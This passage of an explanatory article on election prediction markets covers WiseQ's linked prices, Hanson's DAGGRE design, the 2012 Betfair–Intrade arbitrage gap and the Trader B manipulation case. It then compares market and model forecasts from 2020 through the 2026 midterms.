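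The two rules were also weak benchmarks. A statistical model that simulates the whole election produces its own forecasts for pairs and would have been a harder test, though such models had faults too. In *Intrade to the 57th power* (2012), on his blog, Andrew Gelman recalled that when he worked with Nate Silver a few years earlier, Silver's forecasts had nearly the same correlation between any two states, whether or not they were close together.

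### The morning after the first debate

On 4 October, WiseQ's prices gave Romney a 17% chance of winning the presidency. The odds that Pennock gives for that day, 41% for Romney if he won Ohio and 90% for Obama if Obama did, also came from WiseQ. Romney's 41% is the price of "Romney wins Ohio and the presidency" divided by the price of "Romney wins Ohio". Together the figures imply that Romney had about a 23% chance in Ohio:

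0.23 × 41% + 0.77 × 10% ≈ 17%

The same arithmetic gives him about a 44% chance in Florida and 39% in Virginia. If the three states had been independent, his chance of winning all three would have been about 4%. On WiseQ it was just over 11%, a difference that separate state markets cannot show.

Dudík and colleagues suggest that campaigns could use such figures to decide where to spend money. Campaigns would need to be careful, because if Romney had won Ohio, he would most likely have done better across the country too. Advertising in Ohio alone would have gained him far less than the jump from 17% to 41%.

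The market also produced whole probability distributions. When it opened betting on September's job growth, the distribution was centred just above the previous month's figure of 142,000. By 4 October it had shifted down towards the 114,000 that the government announced the next day. Only 37 people ever bet on economic figures, so luck may explain a good deal of this success.

### How much the traders and the links added

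The presidential prices were already very accurate when WiseQ opened, so much of its success in the presidential races came from information the designers had put in at the start. Dudík and colleagues set these opening prices by hand and do not name their source, but Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock had proposed using polls or historical averages in their earlier paper. The opening prices for the Senate, House and governors' races were less accurate, and traders improved them considerably. The players with the best returns had put the largest share of their points into those races.

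To find out what the constraints and the liquidity parameter contributed, Dudík and colleagues replayed the recorded trades under different settings. The best value of b varied enormously. Applied to the Florida purchase above, the extremes look like this:

| b | Cost of 100 shares | New price | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.7 | 0.99 | Best for Senate, House and governors |
| 500 | 53.5 | 0.56 | Used for most of October |
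| 3,000 | 51.4 | 0.52 | Best for presidential results |

With b at 3,000, a typical trader hardly moves the price, so the best presidential market would have stayed close to its opening forecasts. The other races had few traders and poor opening prices, so each trade needed to move the price more. An operator could not have known the best values of b in advance, but could reasonably use a lower b where trading is light and the opening prices are doubtful.

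Dudík, Rogers and colleagues later worked out the theory in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (2017). Cautious traders stop buying before the price reaches their consensus. A lower b reduces this shortfall, but the price then takes more trades to settle. The paper also shows that when a question has several possible answers, markets with unlinked prices need between half and twice as many trades as those with linked prices to reach the same accuracy.

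The gain from linking in the WiseQ replays depends on how the forecasts are scored. With b at its best value for each design, linked prices had better log scores than unlinked ones on the bets people had made, on the presidential results and on the other races. On the quadratic score, linked prices were clearly better only for the other races, and unlinked prices did slightly better on the presidential results. Dudík and colleagues were not surprised, since they had built the market maker to optimise the log score. Linking may have helped mostly by making a few extreme prices less extreme, which affects the log score much more than the quadratic score. The clearest benefit was in bets on how many races a party would win, where unlinked markets did much worse even with the best b.

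The replays depend on guesses about the most each trader would have paid, because WiseQ recorded what people paid but not their maximum. For someone who paid 0.535 a share, Dudík and colleagues drew that maximum at random from between 0.535 and 1. They did this five times for the whole set of trades, which shows how much the random draws matter but doesn't test the assumption behind them. Real traders might also have made different bets if they had faced different prices. The replays are decent evidence that linking prices helps in thinly traded races, but they don't reliably show how much it helps.

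### Hanson's objection

Hanson criticized WiseQ's approach in *Combo Markets, Live!*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He named WiseQ as an example of markets that "allow inconsistencies, often big". He argued that these inconsistencies can slow the spread of information and cost the operator a lot of money when clever traders find them.

He was right that contradictions remain. Suppose Florida, Ohio and Virginia all stand at 0.50, and for each pair of them the bet "the same party wins both" costs 0.30. Each bet's price is consistent with the prices of its two states. But with two parties and three states, the same party must win at least two states, so someone who buys all three bets pays 0.90 and collects at least 1. Only a constraint that covers all three states at once rules this out. A program could easily check all 20,825 groups of three among 51 contests, but there are quadrillions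 of groups of all sizes.

The danger to the operator is smaller than Hanson's post suggests. Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock proved that the operator's total loss is limited, although the limit rises as people trade more kinds of contract. Neither Hanson nor the WiseQ study measured the contradictions that remained in WiseQ, so it is unclear whether they were "often big".

Hanson and his colleagues at George Mason University took the opposite approach in DAGGRE, a market in world events for the American intelligence community. They arranged its questions in a Bayesian network, a diagram that links directly related questions and assumes that any other connection runs through those links. In *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Sun, Hanson and colleagues (2012) showed how to keep every price exactly consistent as long as the network is not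 too densely linked. Their method also let traders place more bets by reusing points that earlier bets were certain to return. An ordinary laptop could handle a thousand questions in a fraction of a second.

The drawback of exactness is that people cannot bet on connections that the network lacks. Hanson admitted in *We Can Do Low-Treewidth Combinatorial Prediction Markets!*, on Overcoming Bias, that the best answers to real questions do not fit such a simple network. A reader commented that American elections would be an especially bad case, because the results are so far from independent. DAGGRE had only about 100 questions at a time and 300 users a month, according to Hanson's *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2013). Users of its successor, SciCast, could add connections themselves, but had to stake a minimum amount to make up for the extra computation.

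Laskey, Sun and colleagues, including Hanson, judge the rival design more generously in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2018). They say it falls short of a full combinatorial market but puts no limit on the combinations people may trade. That freedom seems worth some contradictory prices in an election game where players invent their own bets, though exactness matters more when professional traders are betting real money.

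Some of WiseQ's designers later tried to reduce the compromise. Dudík and Lahaie worked with Kroer and colleagues on *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016), which removes all arbitrage with the help of a general-purpose optimisation program. The worst cases remain intractable, but the researchers expected typical ones to be manageable and got more accurate forecasts on real market data. Pennock and Rothschild instead narrowed the range of bets. In *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities* (2021), they worked with Dudík, Wang and colleagues to design a market in which traders bet that a number will fall within an interval of their choice.

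Commercial exchanges have mostly avoided the problem by leaving combinations to dealers. On Kalshi, an American exchange, traders ask for a quote on each combination they want. Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) found in *ParlayMarket* that the gap between buying and selling prices averaged 11.9 cents for combinations and 5.1 cents for simple contracts with similar amounts outstanding. They propose a market maker that keeps one number for each event and one for each pair of events. For 51 state contests, it would keep 1,326 numbers instead of 2.25 quadrillion probabilities. All prices would come from the same distribution, so they could not contradict one another, but the distribution would only approximate any dependence among three or more states that their pairs do not capture.

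## Contradictory prices in 2012 and the markets' record in later elections

Linking the prices inside one market does not stop two separate exchanges from disagreeing about the same contract. At 4 p.m. Eastern time on 3 October 2012, a few hours before the first debate, a trader on Betfair was offering a contract worth $1 if Mitt Romney won the presidency for 19.6 cents. On Intrade, buyers were bidding 29.8 cents for the same contract. Rothschild and Pennock (2014), in *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets*, worked out what someone could earn by buying on Betfair and selling on Intrade, in cents per contract and before fees:

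| | Betfair | Intrade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney wins | +80.4 | −70.2 | +10.2 |
| Obama wins | −19.6 | +29.8 | +10.2 |

This arbitrage tied up about 90 cents until election day. Betfair took up to 5% of winnings, or up to 4 cents if Romney won. That would have left a profit of at least 6 cents, before Intrade's flat fee of $5 a month.

Rothschild and Pennock followed ten heavily traded contracts from the 2012 campaign and found contradictions of this kind in all ten. On all but two days of the year, buyers on Betfair were offering more for Obama than sellers on Intrade were asking. The gap was more than five points on 64 of the last 85 days and peaked at 23 points on election night. A small trader's costs were about 3% for a contract priced near 50 cents and 6% at most.

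### The field trial

The displayed prices might have been out of date, so Rothschild and Pennock traded with real money. Every day for eight days, they chose at random which of two sets of contracts to trade and when, and bought equal amounts on both sides. For each purchase, they first offered a tenth of a cent more than the highest bid, then raised their offer until they had all the shares they wanted. They also recorded the order books, the lists of unfilled offers, every two minutes.

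Rothschild and Pennock often got better prices than those displayed. On 16 August, the cheapest visible offer for Obama on Intrade was 56.9 cents, but they bought at 56.6. On Betfair they sold at 63.7 cents when the best visible bid was 63.3. Twice they bought every share on offer at the best price, and within minutes the same number was on sale again. People and programs were waiting to trade without displaying their orders, because a displayed order gives away information and someone with fresher news can exploit the order. Rothschild and Pennock call these hidden orders the "shadow order book".

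They staked $3,686 over three months and earned 6.38% after fees, or about $235. Their trades had no measurable effect on prices, and at midnight, after they had finished, the gap was wider than it had ever been. They estimate that a trader could have made $15,000 to $20,000 over the last months of the campaign, compared with $1,000 to $5,000 from the visible orders alone.

The trial shows that the profit was real, but the larger estimate is much less certain. Half the money went into a single trade of about $1,842, while one bid on Betfair on 16 August was worth nearly $12,000, so it is not surprising that the trades hardly affected the market. The trial could not test what would happen if someone closed the gap completely.

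### Why nobody closed the gap

Rothschild and Pennock think the opportunity was too risky for small traders, who had to worry about exchange rates and about whether the exchange would survive. Intrade froze all accounts in March 2013, after finding irregularities in its books, and took until November to repay everyone. They think a financial firm could manage those risks but would hardly bother for a one-time profit in the tens of thousands. Few people had accounts on both exchanges anyway, since Betfair barred Americans and Intrade catered to them.

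But the gap should have narrowed even without arbitrage, because traders on each exchange could see the other's price and learn from it. Rothschild and Pennock had presented their findings in October 2012, and economists and newspapers had publicised them. Looking for another explanation, they found that a single Intrade trader had supplied 35% of the money backing Romney in the last two weeks. That trader could have made the same bets 20% to 25% more cheaply on Betfair.

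### The trader who backed Romney

Intrade gave Rothschild and the economist Rajiv Sethi an anonymous record of every trade in its presidential market, about 287,000 transactions by 6,300 accounts. In *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) call the large Romney backer Trader B, who bet only on Romney, held almost all of those bets to the end and lost nearly $6.9 million.

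On the afternoon of election day, the order books contained bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28% to 30% of face value, and offers of more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70% to 71%. Obama's price climbed on Betfair that evening but hardly moved on Intrade. Between 7:30 and 9 p.m., Trader B spent more than $375,000 holding Intrade's prices in place. When the trader withdrew, Obama's price quickly jumped to the Betfair level. About an hour later Trader B returned, supporting a much lower price for Romney, and the gap reopened.

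The records therefore show that one account kept Intrade's price away from Betfair's that evening, but not why. Rothschild and Sethi rule out arbitrage, because Trader B was buying on the exchange where Romney contracts cost more. They also doubt that the trader was insuring stock market investments. During the first debate, Obama's price fell from about 71 to 65 and share prices slipped slightly, so a bet on Romney would have been poor insurance against a rise in shares. They cannot rule out that Trader B thought Romney was underpriced and found Betfair too difficult to use.

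They find a political motive most plausible. A higher price for Romney might have kept up donations, morale and turnout, and 9 p.m. was when the polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state to finish voting. The timing is suggestive, but Trader B returned an hour later, when there were no swing-state voters left to encourage. That fits a trader who stubbornly believed Romney would win at least as well. Rothschild and Pennock had concluded that there was "active manipulation", but the evidence better supports the later paper's phrase, "at least one likely manipulator".

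Trader B's trades also cannot explain the whole gap, which went back to March 2011. A similar gap in Obama's favour on Betfair had opened in 2008 and closed by mid-October. Trader B kept nearly everything to the end, but the median holding time was about six days, so much of the buying came in the last week of the campaign.

Most of the other traders were partisans too. Of the accounts that traded Obama or Romney contracts, 87% never switched sides, and accounts without a strong lean produced only 15% of the volume. Even so, Intrade's forecasts were about as well calibrated as sophisticated averages of polls. Rothschild and Sethi point to a model that Pennock and Sethi had developed with two colleagues, in which money gradually moves to the better forecasters, which makes the price more accurate. But the model depends on a long series of bets, and each presidential election happens only once.

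### Contradictions within one exchange, and two remedies

Prices on a single exchange could also contradict each other. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2012, a trader on Intrade could at times sell contracts on every candidate to finish second for a total of up to $1.08, though only one contract could pay out. One morning in September 2011, a trader could buy "Democratic Party to win" for 49.1 cents and sell "Obama to win" for 50.1 cents, though a win for Obama would almost certainly be a win for his party.

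Errors like these clustered at the busiest moments. For a few minutes just after the polls closed in New Hampshire, contracts on all the candidates for second place together cost as little as 59 cents. Rothschild and Pennock believe traders were watching the main contract and neglecting the related ones.

Their first remedy is for exchanges to handle related contracts in one auction. Suppose one of three candidates must win, and three traders each want 100 shares. One bids 45 cents for A, another 35 cents for B and the third 25 cents for C. If each contract has its own auction, no one can trade because there are no sellers. A joint auction can accept all three bids, collect $105 and pay $100 to the trader who backed the winner.

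In general, the auctioneer fills a fraction x of each order, where the trader has asked for q shares at a price of p. For every possible outcome, the fractions must satisfy

sum over all orders of x × q × (w − p) ≤ 0

where w is 1 if the order wins in that outcome and 0 if it loses. The auctioneer then never loses money, unlike a market maker, who accepts a limited loss. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under constraints of this form, picks the fractions that allow the most trade. It can easily handle the 539 possible totals of electoral votes for one party. It cannot handle every combination of states, for which Rothschild and Pennock recommend approximations like the one in WiseQ.

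The second remedy is a simpler trading screen, or "wizard", which asks traders what they expect to happen and turns their answers into orders. Most exchanges make selling more confusing than buying, although selling one candidate is the same bet as buying all the others. A simpler screen might also persuade traders in the shadow order book to reveal what they think.

A joint auction would remove many contradictions within an exchange. Neither remedy would have closed the gap between Betfair and Intrade, which were separate companies, or deterred someone prepared to lose millions.

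### Limited stakes in 2020 and 2022

A cap on stakes would have stopped Trader B. PredictIt, an American exchange, allowed each trader at most $850 per contract. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2021), in *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections*, compared its prices with The Economist's model, which combined polls and fundamentals, in 13 swing states on every day from 1 April to 2 November 2020. They used the Brier score, which is the quadratic score without the minus sign, so lower is better:

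| Forecast | All 216 days | Day before the election |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.152 | 0.134 |
| Market | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Average of the two | 0.150 | 0.123 |

The market was more accurate in the early months, especially in April, and the model was more accurate from September. Averaging the two forecasts helped because their errors differed. The model put Joe Biden's chances too high in Florida, at 78%, and he lost there. The market put his chances too low in Minnesota and New Hampshire, which he won comfortably.

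The Brier score squares each error, so it penalises large misses heavily. If one forecast misses by 0.7 in one state and 0.1 in another, and a second forecast does the reverse, each scores 0.25. The average of the two forecasts misses by 0.4 in both states and scores 0.16.

Sethi and colleagues also simulated a trader who believed the model and started with $1,000 in each state. The trader would have made 16% overall, but would have lost money if Biden had lost Arizona and Wisconsin, which he won by a combined 31,141 votes. Because there were only 13 races and their results were correlated, the overall ranking of market and model means little. The change over time is more informative, and it is consistent with Rothschild's finding from 2008 that markets are most useful early.

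The cap did not keep out irrational traders. On 8 November, when news organisations had already called Arizona for Biden, PredictIt's prices implied only an 86% chance that he had won it. Late that month, bettors were paying up to 9 cents on the dollar for a Trump victory by at least 280 electoral votes, an outcome that Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* rightly calls impossible.

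In 2022 market prices pointed to a Republican wave that never came, while the polls were very accurate on average. Days before the vote, PredictIt gave the Republicans a 72% chance of winning the Senate, which FiveThirtyEight considered a toss-up. In Gelman's *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022), Rothschild suggested that PredictIt's traders leaned right and that its cap on bets made the problem worse, because a "very confident person cannot swoop in and correct" a biased price. He thought that markets provide information early in a campaign and when news is breaking, but tend to converge towards the polls late in the campaign. On election night, he said, their prices had reflected the results faster than anything else.

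The 72% price shows that convergence can be far from complete. The cap keeps out rich traders who want to distort the price, but also those who know better than the crowd.

Without the cap, the amount of money in the market matters more. Manipulation isn't easy, according to Good Authority's *the perils of election prediction markets*, but it gets easier when little money is at stake. Even a large amount of money is only partial protection, since Intrade had the most heavily traded market on the 2012 presidential race. The incentive to manipulate may also have grown, because CNN now includes Kalshi's prices in its election coverage under a contract between the two companies.

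### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Polymarket and Kalshi, now the two leading prediction markets, favoured Donald Trump for weeks before he won in 2024. Nate Silver's final polling average had Kamala Harris ahead by 48.6% to 47.6% (Forster 2026, *Nate Silver Reveals 'Insane' Pattern in Final Election Forecasts*). Trump's win counts in the markets' favour, but it was one election, and a one-point lead in the national polls did not mean that Harris was likely to win the Electoral College.

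Morris (2026), a forecaster who runs the website FiftyPlusOne, notes in *Everything you wanted to know about prediction markets, with Rajiv Sethi* that a large French trader got information from privately commissioned surveys in 2024. Sethi told Morris that markets depend on polls and would become more volatile and less accurate if public polling became scarce. Markets did have one clear advantage in 2024, because they kept producing odds after Biden withdrew while modellers spent weeks updating their forecasts.

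Rossbach (2026), in *When Do Prediction Markets Improve Election Forecasts?*, tested the idea that markets help early on the same set of Senate and governors' races throughout each campaign. He averaged market prices with a model based on polls and fundamentals, and measured how much this changed the model's Brier score:

| Time before the election | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 28% lower | 28% lower |
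| 30 days | 5% lower | 14% lower |
| 1 day | Higher | Little difference |

The pattern held when Rossbach removed the most influential races, changed his assumptions about polling errors, and looked at 56 presidential contests separately. The early gain was larger in close races and races with few polls. This is the best recent support for Rothschild's view, although it covers only two election years.

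Averaging the market's forecast with the model's could have produced the 28% improvement even if the market was no more accurate than the model, provided their errors were different enough. If two forecasts have equal Brier scores and their errors have a correlation of r, their average has a score (1 + r)/2 times as large, so a correlation of 0.44 would be enough.

Markets failed conspicuously in several elections in 2026. On the day of Brazil's presidential election, Polymarket gave Flávio Bolsonaro about an 80% chance, but Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won with 51.8% of the vote. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article that mentions other upsets, in Serbia and Wisconsin. It also reports that traders appeared to have been wrong about Israel's next prime minister and still disagreed three days after the polls closed.

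Because a list of upsets cannot show whether markets are well calibrated, Yglesias (2026), in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, collected the prices for every American primary that year with a market on Kalshi or Polymarket. Candidates priced at a 75% chance won about 75% of the time, and the only notable error was a slight bias towards long shots.

Yglesias nevertheless doubts that the markets added much to the polls. Francesca Hong led the polls in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, and traders treated her as almost certain to win because of that lead, but she lost.

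The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 led to several competing assessments of the forecasts. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, reports that Polymarket gave the Democrats a 94.5% chance of winning the House and Kalshi 94%, while the models ranged from 84% to 98%. The Democrats won easily. On the quadratic score, a forecast of 98% scores −0.0004 and one of 94% scores −0.0036, so this one result barely distinguishes Morris's own model, which gave 98%, from the markets.

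Individual races provide more evidence, but sources disagree about which forecaster was most accurate. McClure (2026), in *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, found that Polymarket had a better Brier score than Silver's model, but warned against generalising from one contest. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, reported that markets had beaten late polls at picking the winners of several key races. This is a weak test because it ignores the probabilities and covers few races. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, reported that the newspaper ranked FiftyPlusOne first among all forecasters.

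The Times analysis, as quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), also found that markets did no better than statistical forecasts for most of the campaign, but did better near election day, when forecasts and polls had become stale. The markets' failure to beat forecasts earlier in the campaign is compatible with Rossbach's results, since a market can improve a model without beating it. Their late advantage runs against his results, because the markets he studied stopped helping just before the election.

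Late news may account for some of the difference. On election day, Silver reported that market prices and his own forecasts differed by only 3 points in the average state. The largest gap he found was in the Nevada governor's race, where Polymarket gave the Republican incumbent, Joe Lombardo, an 81% chance of losing and Silver's model put it at just over 50%. Silver suggested that bettors were already factoring in data on early voting.
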